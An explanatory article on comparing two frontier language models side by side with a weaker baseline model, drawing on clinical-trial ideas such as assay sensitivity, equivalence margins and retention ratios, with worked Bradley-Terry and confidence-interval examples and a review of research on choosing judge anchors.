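# Comparing two frontier language models side by side with a weaker baseline

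## What the comparison is and the terms it uses

In a side-by-side comparison of language models, someone gives the same prompt to several models and judges their answers against one another. In the three-model version, two of the models, A and B, are frontier models, which are highly capable models whose relative quality is in question. The third, C, is a baseline, which the person running the comparison expects to do worse than both.

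Suppose a housing charity wants a model to draft letters for tenants. A caseworker writes one prompt ("Write to a landlord asking for a deposit back, in plain English, under 200 words") and gives it to two leading models, A and B, and to C, a small, cheap model from the year before. A's letter is 170 words long, states the sum and sets a date for a reply. B's letter is just as clear and a little warmer, but sets no date. C's letter is 310 words long and threatens court action in its second sentence. The caseworker narrowly prefers A's letter to B's and would send either before C's. The caseworker is the evaluator, and each letter is an answer, meaning one model's output from one prompt. The same model may well write a different letter if given the prompt again.

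That one sitting contains three comparisons. Comparing A with B helps the evaluator choose between the two leading models. Comparing each of them with C helps the evaluator judge whether that model is worth its price over the cheap one, and both could be much better than C even if there is no gap between A and B. The two comparisons with C also help check the test, since an evaluator who can't tell even C's letter from the others has learned little from a tie between A and B. However, they are a poor substitute for comparing A with B directly.

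### Why people compare models this way

Developers usually release a model with a table of its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. The scores of leading models are now often too close to guide a choice. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, both designed as coding assistants. In *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (Interconnects, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he had barely looked at their benchmark scores.

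In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert describes running the same benchmarks three times on each of 14 models while his team worked on the open model Olmo 3. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If two equally good models are each run on GPQA once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 times the square root of 2), so a one-point lead is little evidence that one model is better. Scores on other benchmarks vary less between runs, but developers also run those benchmarks under different conditions. Longer time limits alone raised GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, by 6 to 15 points.

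The case against release-day scores is a reason to try the models, but trying a single prompt on each, the easiest way to do so, isn't necessarily a better guide than the scores. The differences that Interconnects described emerged over several days of ordinary work. Codex needed more detailed instructions for routine chores such as tidying up a branch of code, while Claude could generally work out what the fix required.

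This way of comparing models is nevertheless popular. *We made Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, and Claude build the same apps* (2026), a post by TryAI, a company that sells access to models, describes the "build-off", in which people give a new coding model one prompt and post a clip of the resulting app. TryAI gave three such prompts to four leading models, with their names visible, and included no weaker model. The two Claude models tied for first on an animated Rubik's cube, and GPT-5.5 won on a particle simulation. Journalists run the same kind of contest. For Tom's Guide, Amanda Caswell used five prompts in *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Claude Opus 5.5 with 5 everyday prompts* and fifteen in *I gave Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 15 impossible prompts*.

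Weaker models are rarer in these tests, and some are included by accident. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) asked two newly released models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a code format for drawings. A compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, small enough to run on a laptop, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It also won on a backup prompt, for a flamingo on a unicycle. Willison knew which model had made each drawing, and very much doubted that the laptop model was more useful than Opus.

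Zhang (2026), in *Opus 4.7 isn't dumb, it's just lazy*, turned this into a three-way comparison by adding the previous Claude model, Opus 4.6, as a baseline. Zhang worded the pelican task four ways, took one answer per model for each wording, and did not describe any attempt to hide the models' names. On the first wording, Zhang ranked Qwen first, Opus 4.6 second and Opus 4.7 last. On the fourth, a long and detailed prompt, Zhang liked Qwen's pelican best but thought Opus 4.7 had drawn the best bicycle frame. Opus 4.7 ranked clearly first in a separate Zhang project where frontier models rate one another. A "weaker baseline" is a model expected to do worse at a kind of work, but it can easily do better on a single drawing.

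Blinding means hiding from the evaluator which model wrote which answer. For *We Blind-Tested ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini* (2026), two newsletter writers hid the models' names and asked readers to vote on their answers to eight prompts. They did not include a weaker model. Claude won four rounds, Gemini three and ChatGPT one, with 134 people voting in the first round and 111 in the last. Three answers can be matched to three models in six ways, so a reader guessing at random would get all three right one time in six. Blinding is weaker if the same letter always marks the same model, because a reader who recognises one answer's style then knows which answer is that model's in every later round. The writers did move the letters around, though by their own account not very well. Many readers still assumed that each letter stayed with one model, which could have influenced their votes.

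A site from late 2026, *Make No Mistakes*, comes closer to the design with a deliberate baseline. Its author, who publishes as jock.pl, sent current Claude and GPT models a one-line request for a to-do app and put the working results online under the models' names. The site includes Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both about a year old, to show what the same prompt used to produce. It covers six tasks, with one attempt per setting, and the author labels the results "not a ranking". An evaluator always compares models at particular settings, and the setting can decide the result. According to a footnote, at the highest reasoning setting every current Claude model used its entire output allowance on thinking and never began the file.

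### Scores, pairs and rankings

One way the caseworker could record a verdict on the three letters is to score each one alone, which is called the pointwise format. Out of ten, A might get 8, B 8 and C 5. AI4RA, a University of Idaho project, scored four models' outputs on 400 items against nine criteria, such as fluency and factuality, and included Gemma 3 as an "underperforming model for comparative purposes". Pointwise scores give a sense of how far apart the answers are, since they show C three marks behind. But they lose small preferences, such as the caseworker's preference for A's letter over B's, because both letters got 8.

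In the pairwise format, the evaluator sees two answers at a time and picks the better one or calls a tie. Three models make three pairs, and the caseworker's verdicts would be A over B, A over C, and B over C. These verdicts record the narrow preference for A over B, but not the size of each gap unless the evaluator also notes how clear each win was. In the ranking format, the evaluator puts all three answers in order at once, here A, B, C. This takes a single pass, but like pairwise verdicts without those notes, it doesn't show that A beat B narrowly while B beat C easily.

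Ranking also forces an evaluator's preferences to be transitive, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Pairwise verdicts can break this rule. Leaving ties aside, three verdicts can come out in eight ways (2 × 2 × 2). Six match the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. An evaluator who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle on a quarter of prompts, on average.

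How often real evaluators do this depends on who they are, and the best figures are for language models. A language model used as an evaluator is called a judge. According to an article in ACM Queue, the usual reasons for using one are that human experts are expensive, slow or unavailable, and that models now outperform them on some tasks. Another reason is the number of comparisons. A caseworker can compare three letters in a few minutes, but 200 prompts with three pairs each make 600 comparisons, and careful testers repeat each one. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran every comparison twice in each order, since judges tend to favour an answer for its position. They then averaged the probabilities that the judge assigned to each answer. If a judge gives A's answer 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, A's figure for that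 prompt is 0.65.

Xu and colleagues then counted violations of transitivity. One of their test cases matches the three-way design, with two models close to each other (Yi-34B and Qwen1.5-72B) and a third far behind (Mistral-7B). With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, about 4% of prompts produced non-transitive verdicts. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 23% did, which is not far below the rate from coin tossing. When all three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo's rate rose to about 8%. Both judges are old and current ones presumably do better, but the gap between them suggests that a cycle on a single prompt reflects the evaluator at least as much as the models. Averaging over many prompts also tends to remove cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models.

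### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry formula

A win rate summarizes pairwise verdicts over many prompts. It is the share of comparisons that one model wins against another, with a tie usually counting as half a win. If the caseworker tries 40 prompts and A wins 18, B wins 14 and 8 are ties, A's win rate against B is (18 + 4) / 40, or 55%, and B's is 45%. With a single verdict, the win rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

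A model's win rate depends on its opponents. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) ranks models on 33 real design briefs, using 4,311 blind votes by 68 professional designers, and includes a human designer's work as a reference. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each have a win rate of 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69 to 76%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 12%. These rates are measured against the whole field, so one of the two models at 73% might still win more of their direct comparisons.

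To get from a pile of pairwise results to a single scale, evaluators mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model one number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is the constant 2.718... Take strengths of 1.79 for A, 1.39 for B and 0 for C, chosen so that e^a is about 6, e^b about 4 and e^c exactly 1. Then A beats B with probability 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%. A beats C with probability 6/7, about 86%, and B beats C with probability 4/5, or 80%. Only the differences between strengths matter; adding 10 to all three changes none of these figures. The formula also runs backwards. The difference a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds that A beats B, so an observed win rate of 60% (odds of 1.5) implies that A's strength exceeds B's by about 0.41.

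Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express the same strengths on a stretched scale, where one unit of strength is about 174 points. Contra Labs rates Fable 5.2 at 1713, Opus 5.5 at 1691 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1121. On the standard Elo scale, those ratings imply that Fable's design would beat Opus's about 53% of the time, and that Fable's and Opus's designs would beat DeepSeek's about 97% and 96% of the time, respectively. These numbers roughly illustrate the three-way design, in which almost any evaluator would get two of the comparisons right and the third is close to a coin toss.

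The formula assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength, so it cannot represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. The formula also needs a fair number of verdicts. After a single win for A over B, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite, because A won the only recorded comparison.

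### The same idea on a large scale

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two well-known automatic rankings, also compare models with a baseline. Each uses a fixed set of several hundred prompts. For each prompt, a judge compares every model's answer with that of the same fixed model, called the anchor, and the ranking depends on how well each model does against it. AlpacaEval's anchor is GPT-4-Turbo. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a record of the judgments for 72 models on 500 prompts, lists GPT-4-0314 as the anchor and a GPT-4 model as the judge, which marks on a five-step scale.

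The small design uses fewer prompts than these anchor-based rankings and differs from them in two other ways. It includes the baseline C because the evaluator expects C to lose, whereas an anchor can be a strong model. GPT-4-Turbo was among the strongest models available when AlpacaEval's developers picked it. The larger difference is that the small design compares A with B directly, while an anchor-based ranking compares each only with the anchor. In the Arena-Hard data, for example, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B has an average score of 0.715 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.714, but the judge never saw their answers side by side.

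Using one of 20 models as an anchor and comparing the rest only with it takes 19 pairings, instead of the 190 needed to compare them all with each other. However, the ranking can change with the choice of anchor, as it did when Xu and colleagues tried different ones. With three models, skipping the direct comparison of A with B only reduces the number of pairings from three to two.

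## What each pattern of results means

Drug researchers have long compared two promising treatments with a third that they expect to do worse, and a weaker baseline model is useful for mostly the same reasons. Suppose one group of patients takes a new drug, another takes an established one, and both groups improve by the same amount. The new drug may work as well as the established one, or neither drug may have done anything, perhaps because most of the patients were about to recover anyway. To find out which, researchers give a third group a placebo, a treatment with no drug in it. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could evidently detect a working drug, so the new drug's equally good result is evidence that it works too. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the tie between the two drugs is very weak evidence that the new one works.

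The FDA's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish a treatment that works from one that works less well or not at all. In a comparison of language models, sensitivity depends on the prompt as well as the evaluator. If any model could answer a prompt perfectly, even a sharp-eyed caseworker couldn't use the responses to tell which model writes better letters.

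A trial of St John's wort, a herbal remedy, shows how much the third group can matter. In *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) in major depressive disorder* (2002), 340 American adults with major depression took the herb, the antidepressant sertraline or a placebo for eight weeks, without knowing which. About 24% of the herb group, 25% of the sertraline group and 32% of the placebo group responded fully. Without the placebo group, the herb would have looked as good as a standard drug. Neither treatment differed significantly from the placebo on the trial's two main measures. The researchers concluded that the trial did not support the herb, though they added that low sensitivity might explain the result.

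In the three-way comparison, models A and B take the place of the two drugs and C takes the place of the placebo. C matters most as a check when A and B tie. As the FDA points out, a trial that finds one treatment better than another has already demonstrated its sensitivity. So if the caseworker reliably prefers A's letters to B's, C isn't needed to show that the test works, although it may still help with the question of price. A single preference could be luck, and even a consistent one could reflect a bias, for instance towards longer letters.

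This design is uncommon in medicine. Wangge, Klungel and colleagues (2010), in *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, reviewed 232 trials meant to show that a new drug was not much worse than an existing one. Only 14 had a placebo group to check sensitivity, yet 209 concluded in the new drug's favour. The main obstacle is ethical, since patients on a placebo may go without an effective treatment. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, argue that now that good drugs to prevent migraine exist, trials of new ones should no longer keep people on a placebo for 12 to 24 weeks. They accept that if the established drug doesn't work in a trial, a useless new drug can seem no worse. An evaluator of language models can add a baseline without harming anyone.

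However, C differs from a placebo because it is a working model that may do the task well. The comparison with C is a check on the test only if the evaluator has good reason to expect C to lose. Similarly, when a trial has no placebo group, the FDA asks for evidence from earlier trials that the established drug regularly beats a placebo under similar conditions.

### The six patterns

*Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials* (2022) describes the standard procedure for trials that compare a new drug with an established drug and a placebo. Trialists first test whether the new drug beats the placebo, and only then whether it is close enough to the established drug. An evaluator of models can likewise check how A and B compare with C before interpreting a tie between A and B.

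| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A and B beat C but look alike | Both are better than C at this task, and the test can show a gap as large as theirs over C | Whether there is a smaller gap between A and B |
| All three look alike | Nothing about which frontier model is better | Whether the prompt was too easy, the evaluator missed real differences, or C is as good at this task |
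| A beats B and B beats C | The order A, B, C, and a test sensitive enough to separate A from B | How large each gap is, and whether the order would hold for other answers and prompts |
| A beats B, while B and C look alike | A did better than B here, and B showed no advantage over the cheap model | Whether B is weak at this task or gave one poor answer |
| C beats a frontier model | C's answer was better by this evaluator's standard | Whether C is better at the task, the frontier model misfired, or the evaluator's standard is the wrong one |
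| The preferences form a cycle | No ranking | Whether the verdicts were unsteady or the evaluator was weighing several qualities that conflict |

### When all three look alike

In the trial of St John's wort, all three groups had similar results. *Defined Natural Products as Adjunctive Therapies*, a 2026 review, lists the choice of patients, a lack of sensitivity, and a real lack of effect as possible explanations. The review also pools 18 other comparisons of the herb with a placebo, covering 2,922 patients, in which people taking certain extracts were about 1.5 times as likely to respond. According to the FDA, effective drugs for depression and some other conditions often fail to beat a placebo, even in sound trials. Similar results across all three groups in a single trial are therefore weak evidence that a treatment is useless.

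If all three models do equally well, the simplest explanation to check is that the prompt was too easy. The FDA lists a similar problem in drug trials, where patients who tend to get better anyway can hide a drug's effect by "leaving no room" for it to help. If the charity asks only for a tenant's address in capital letters, all three models will do it perfectly. The caseworker can check for this by listing what a good answer needs and seeing whether every answer has all of it. An impossible prompt also hides differences between the models, because three models that can't see the tenancy agreement will all fail to quote it. In either case, the caseworker needs a different prompt.

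An insensitive evaluator is harder to detect from the answers alone. The caseworker may be tired, or may not know that a letter about a deposit should state the sum. Hiding the models' names doesn't solve this. Wangge and colleagues mention the concern that investigators who expect two drugs to be alike can give all patients similar ratings, even without knowing who took which drug. One direct check is to have someone else change the sum in a copy of A's letter, delete the date for reply and slip the copy in among the other letters. If the caseworker rates it as highly as the original, the problem is the caseworker rather than the models.

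If the prompt was demanding and the evaluator caught the planted fault, the most likely remaining explanation is that C is as good as A and B at this task. If so, the charity could save money by using C, but C can't serve as the baseline for this kind of prompt, and the evaluator needs to find a model that does worse.

### Upsets and cycles

When A beats B but B looks no better than C, B may still be a good model. Trialists face the equivalent problem with what they call an unstable reference, an established drug that works in some trials and not in others. *Single-stage, three-arm, adaptive test strategies for non-inferiority trials with an unstable reference* (2021) suggests judging the new drug by its lead over the placebo, together with the established drug's usual lead. Suppose the established drug beat the placebo by 10 points in earlier trials, and the new drug needs to keep at least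 half of that lead. If the established drug has no effect this time, the new drug can still qualify by beating the placebo by at least 5 points.

If B's letters have usually scored three marks higher than C's but score the same today, B has probably given an unusually poor answer. A's win over C still counts, but its win over B reflects that poor answer more than the usual gap between the frontier models. Asking B for a few more letters would help the evaluator check this.

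Results can also look inconsistent because some gaps are too small for the test to detect. In *A Double-blind, randomized trial of St John's wort, fluoxetine, and placebo*, the herb did significantly better than fluoxetine, an established antidepressant, but its lead over the placebo was only a trend. The researchers attributed this to a sample 25% smaller than planned. Without the placebo group, readers could easily have taken the win over fluoxetine as proof that the herb works. More generally, a test can fail to separate C from either A or B and still show that A clearly beats B.

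If C beats a frontier model, it is worth reading the answers before drawing any conclusion about the models. The win may be limited to one narrow task, as when a laptop model drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7. A frontier model can also lose because of its settings, as happened to the models that used up their whole output allowance on thinking. The evaluator may be rewarding the wrong thing, such as the extra length of C's answers. The result may also be due to chance. In the 2002 trial, more patients responded fully to the placebo than to sertraline, but the difference was well within what chance could produce, and the researchers did not conclude that the placebo was the better treatment. If C keeps winning on new prompts, it probably is better at the task.

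Cycles often come from verdicts that change when a comparison is repeated, especially with weak judges, but an evaluator whose verdicts never change can produce one too. Suppose the caseworker judges letters on clarity, warmth and thoroughness, and prefers whichever of two letters is better on at least two of these. From best to worst, the letters rank A, B, C on clarity; B, C, A on warmth; and C, A, B on thoroughness. Then A beats B on clarity and thoroughness, B beats C on clarity and warmth, and C beats A on warmth and thoroughness. Repeating the comparisons would give the same cycle every time. To get a ranking, the caseworker has to decide which quality matters most, or score each quality and add up the marks.

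### What a large gap can't show

If A and B both beat C, that is only weak evidence that the test can distinguish A from B. It shows that the test can detect the gap between a frontier model and C, which may be ten times the gap between A and B. Suppose the caseworker notices only differences of at least one mark out of ten, and the letters from A, B and C deserve 8.2, 7.9 and 5.0. The caseworker will always put A and B ahead of C but will never notice the 0.3-mark difference between them, however many similar prompts are added.

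Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem in heart safety. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and this can lead to dangerous rhythms. The concern starts at a lengthening of about 5 milliseconds. To check that a study could detect so small a change, researchers also give people a positive control, a drug known to cause one. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) warns that if the control's effect is too large, detecting it leaves doubt about whether the study could detect 5 milliseconds. Researchers can then look at times away from the peak, when the control's effect is closer to 5 milliseconds. They can also choose a control with a smaller effect.

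Both remedies can be adapted to language models. The evaluator can reread the outputs for the prompts where C came close to A and B, and check whether the verdicts still hold. Or the evaluator can add a second baseline much closer to the frontier models. The planted fault also works if it is small, because noticing one missing date is a harder test for a caseworker than noticing that C's letter is 110 words over the limit.

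### Why "no difference found" doesn't mean "equal"

Failing to find a difference between A and B does not show that they are equal, but even professional researchers often assume it does. Pater (2004), in *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the researchers had tried to show that one treatment was better, failed, and declared the two equivalent. Only 23% had set a limit on how much the treatments could differ and tested whether the results fell within it.

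That limit is the equivalence margin. Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* that proving two treatments exactly equal would take an infinite number of patients, so researchers decide how large a difference they are willing to ignore. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they call the treatments equivalent.

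The charity could do this with its 40 prompts, on which A had a win rate of 55% against B. Suppose it decided beforehand to treat the models as equal if A's true win rate was between 40% and 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 69%. It includes 50% and extends well past 60%, so 40 prompts were too few to show either that A is better or that the models are equal.

Sometimes only one side of the margin matters. If B costs half as much as A, the charity only needs to know that B isn't much worse. Clinical trial researchers call this a non-inferiority test. B fails it here because A's true win rate could still be as high as 69%.

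The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results. Anyone who chooses it afterwards can widen it until the models count as equal. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages setting or changing margins after the fact, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence them.

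A margin can also be too wide to mean anything. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* (Tang, Yu and Tang, 2014) requires three results together: the new drug must beat the placebo, it must not be worse than the established drug by more than the margin, and the established drug must beat the placebo by more than the margin. Without the last condition, if the charity were willing to ignore differences of 3.5 marks, C's letter with 5.0 would count as equal to A's with 8.2.

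Even a sensible margin doesn't protect against a careless test, since most kinds of carelessness make the models look more alike. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial so muddled that half of each group's patients end up in the other group. The groups would look the same whatever the drugs did. The same would happen if someone mixed up the files and put half of A's letters under B's name. An evaluator hoping to find equality may have no reason to hunt for such errors, unlike one hoping to find a difference.

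Small losses can also add up over several comparisons, which clinical trial researchers call biocreep. A charity that switches each year to a cheaper model, each scoring within 0.3 marks of the last, could lose 1.5 marks in five years without any model failing its test. Comparing every new model with the same reference model would reveal the decline.

### The retention ratio

Trialists sometimes express the closeness of two drugs as a share of the established drug's benefit. *The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses* (2009) sets out the idea: researchers measure both drugs' effects from the placebo and ask what fraction of the established drug's effect the new one achieves. With A as the better frontier model, the ratio is

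retention = (B − C) / (A − C)

where each letter stands for that model's score. A ratio of 100% means that B matches A, and 0% means that B is no better than the baseline. With scores of 8.2 for A, 7.9 for B and 5.0 for C, B's lead over C is 2.9 and A's is 3.2, so B retains 2.9 / 3.2, or 91%.

If the evaluator had picked a better baseline, with a score of 7.5, A's and B's own scores would not change. But B's lead over the baseline would be 0.4 and A's would be 0.7, so B would retain only 57% of A's lead. Tang and colleagues mention margins of a half or a third of the established drug's effect, so a new drug has to retain at least 50% or 67% of that effect. B easily meets the 67% standard with the first baseline but fails it with the second.

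The reason is clearer if the formula is rearranged:

retention = 1 − (A − B) / (A − C)

A weaker baseline increases A − C but leaves the gap between A and B at 0.3, so the gap becomes a smaller fraction and the frontier models look closer. With a baseline that scores 2.0, B would retain 95%. A seller can therefore make a cheap model seem nearly as good as the leading one by comparing both with a very weak baseline. Contra Labs' design benchmark rates Fable 5.2 at 1713, Opus 5.5 at 1691 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1121. Opus 5.5 retains 96% on these ratings, and much of that closeness is due to how far behind DeepSeek is.

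A closer baseline also makes the ratio more sensitive to small changes in score. If B's score were 7.7 instead of 7.9, its retention would fall from 91% to 84% with the weak baseline, but from 57% to 29% with the strong one. So a retention ratio means little unless the evaluator also reports the three scores and names the baseline model.

A high ratio does not by itself make the remaining loss acceptable. The European Medicines Agency cautions against defending a margin only as a fraction of a drug's lead over a placebo, because when a drug has a large benefit, patients may need to keep most of it. For the charity, A might score 0.3 marks higher than B because its letter includes a date for a reply. If setting a date gets tenants their deposits back sooner, that is a good reason to use A, even though B retains 91% of A's lead over C.

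## Comparing the two frontier models directly or through the baseline

The retention ratio measures both frontier models relative to the baseline. An evaluator can also rank A and B by how often each beats C, without reading their answers side by side. Comparisons with a weak model are quick to judge, and a caseworker checking whether A and B are worth their price will already have made some. Some larger tests use the same method. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on a website where people vote between two models' answers, also describes an automatic test called Arena Bench. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers to 350 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a fairly weak model by then, and each model's score depended only on those comparisons.

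Comparing the two frontier models by how often each beats the baseline is what clinical trial researchers call an indirect comparison. The model that beats the baseline more often is somewhat more likely to be the better one, but this method wastes most of the evidence in the answers, and it wastes more as the baseline falls further behind.

### An example with 100 prompts

Suppose the caseworker tries 100 prompts. A beats C on 95 of them and B beats C on 93, with no ties. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these win rates into gaps in strength:

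a − c = ln(95/5) = 2.944

b − c = ln(93/7) = 2.587

Subtracting gives a gap between A and B of about 0.36, which means that A should beat B about 59% of the time.

That prediction depends on very few verdicts. If C had won two more of its comparisons with A, both frontier models would have 93 wins and the formula would predict 50%. If C had won two fewer, the formula would predict 71%. If A had won all 100, it would predict that A always beats B. If the caseworker instead compares A and B directly and A wins 59 times out of 100, changing two verdicts moves the figure only to 57% or 61%.

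A confidence interval shows the same weakness. For a win rate p over n prompts, the standard error of the log odds (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). That is 0.459 for A's record against C and 0.392 for B's. Subtracting one record from the other combines their errors, so the standard error of the gap between A and B is √(0.459² + 0.392²), or 0.603. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.82 to 1.54. This means A's win rate against B could be anywhere from roughly 30%, which would make B clearly better, to roughly 82%. With 59 wins for A in 100 direct comparisons, the interval is narrower, at roughly 49% to 69%, and takes half as many comparisons.

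This calculation treats the two win rates as independent, although they come from the same prompts and the same answers by C. Counting the prompts on which A and B got different verdicts avoids that assumption. A lost to C on 5 prompts and B on 7, so their verdicts differ on at most 12 prompts, and on only 2 if B also lost wherever A did. The other 88 to 98 prompts don't help show which model is better, because A and B got the same verdict on them. The prompts where they differ don't settle it either. If each of those were equally likely to favour A or B, A would come out at least this far ahead a quarter of the time or more, whatever the overlap.

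If A's and B's losses to C are unrelated, one model should beat C and the other lose to it on about 11 prompts. On each of those, the chance that A is the one that beat C is 59%, the same as A's chance of winning a direct comparison. Going through C therefore gives a verdict as reliable as a direct comparison's, but on about one prompt in nine instead of every prompt, so the caseworker's 200 comparisons with C provide about as much information as 11 direct ones.

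### What a closer baseline changes

The loss is smaller in medicine, where indirect comparisons are common because companies often test their drugs against a placebo rather than against each other. *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* (Thorlund and Mills, 2012) calculates that an indirect comparison needs 4,000 patients to match the precision of a direct one with 1,000. Each of the two comparisons with the placebo needs 2,000 patients, twice as many as a direct comparison, because their errors add up. This four-to-one ratio assumes, among other things, that results vary about equally in every comparison (*Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons*). That assumption fails when the baseline is very weak, because a win rate near 100% depends on a handful of losses. In the caseworker's example, the ratio is about 18 to one.

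A stronger baseline brings it back down. The table gives the same estimate for A against B in four ways, each with 100 prompts.

| How the caseworker compares A and B | Win rates observed | Standard error | 95% interval for A against B | Worth in direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a weak baseline | A 95%, B 93% | 0.60 | 30% to 82% | 11 |
| Through a closer baseline | A 75%, B 68% | 0.32 | 43% to 72% | 42 |
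| Through a baseline as good as B | A 59%, B 50% | 0.29 | 45% to 72% | 51 |
| Directly | A 59% against B | 0.20 | 49% to 69% | 100 |

A baseline as good as B halves the standard error. A baseline that still loses to A three times out of four and to B two times out of three gives most of that reduction, so C doesn't have to be a frontier model to be much more useful for this purpose. Even with the best baseline, 200 comparisons are only about as informative as 50 direct comparisons between A and B.

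Thorlund and Mills point out that researchers can also combine direct and indirect evidence, which helps a lot when direct trials are few and small. Combining them would hardly help the caseworker, because adding the results against the weak baseline to 100 direct comparisons narrows the interval by only about one percentage point, as much as 11 more prompts would.

A weak baseline can also turn a comparison of which model writes better letters into a comparison of which one blunders less often. C rarely writes a better letter than A or B when they avoid blunders, so most of its wins may come from cases where they refuse the task or address the letter to the tenant, for example. Suppose A blunders on 5% of prompts and B on 7%, and C wins only then. When neither A nor B blunders, B's letter is better 60% of the time. B would win about 58% of direct comparisons, yet the results against C would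 predict that A wins 59%. Testing more prompts would only make the caseworker more confident in the wrong answer, though the results would still be useful for estimating how often each model blunders.

### A test of 22 anchors

The most thorough evidence on comparing two models through a third comes from *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026). The study used 22 models current in 2025 and 750 prompts, of which 500 were practical, such as software problems and logic puzzles, and 250 were for creative writing. Five open models judged all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons.

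The researchers then picked one model as the anchor, kept only the comparisons that involved it, and ranked the models by their win rates against it. They did this for each of the 22 models and used Kendall's tau to measure how well each ranking matched the one based on all pairs. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

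With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The ranking it produced had a tau of 0.957, with only 5 of the 231 model pairs in the wrong order. Using o3, the strongest of the 22 models, as the anchor gave a tau of 0.818, with 21 pairs in the wrong order. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranking model, did almost as badly, with 20 pairs in the wrong order. Plotted against anchor strength, anchor quality forms an upside-down U.

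The evidence is firmer for the strong end of the curve than for the weak end. All five judges gave their worst rankings with o3 as the anchor, but for two of them Llama 4 Maverick was a better anchor than average. Maverick was not a weak model, however. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on the AlpacaEval prompts with 11 models of more varied quality, including Falcon 40B. This early open model, far behind the leaders, is the closest equivalent here to a caseworker's weak baseline. With Falcon as the anchor, 11 of 55 pairs were in the wrong order, compared with one each for Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B.

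Choosing a bad anchor can do as much harm as choosing a bad judge, though people who run such tests usually take more care over the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. When they compared all pairs of models directly, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.333 for the worst judge to 0.514 for the best, a difference of 0.181. For any one judge, tau differed by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and worst anchors.

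Comparing every pair of models agreed only slightly better with the human ranking than using a single anchor did. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from all pairs had a tau of 0.495 with the human ranking, compared with an average of 0.480 for rankings from single anchors. Direct comparisons bring an evaluator closer to what that judge would conclude with full evidence, but they do little to correct a judge whose preferences differ from those of the people who will read the answers.

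### Informativeness

Strong and weak anchors fail for the same reason that C fails in the caseworker's example. If the anchor beats nearly everyone, or loses to nearly everyone, most models get the same verdict and the comparison can't separate them. For about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this with an anchor's informativeness:

I = D / (N × P)

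N is the number of prompts, and P is the number of model pairs compared. D is the number of cases, across all prompts and pairs, in which the two models got different verdicts against the anchor. The caseworker's example has one pair and 100 prompts, and the verdicts differ on 2 to 12 of them, so C's informativeness is between 2% and 12%.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the informativeness of the 22 anchors, meaning the share of comparisons that helped separate two models, ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini. More informative anchors generally produced better rankings, and differences in informativeness accounted for about three-fifths of the variation in ranking quality. Even with o3 Mini, 39% of the comparisons did not help separate the two models, so a test needs more prompts.

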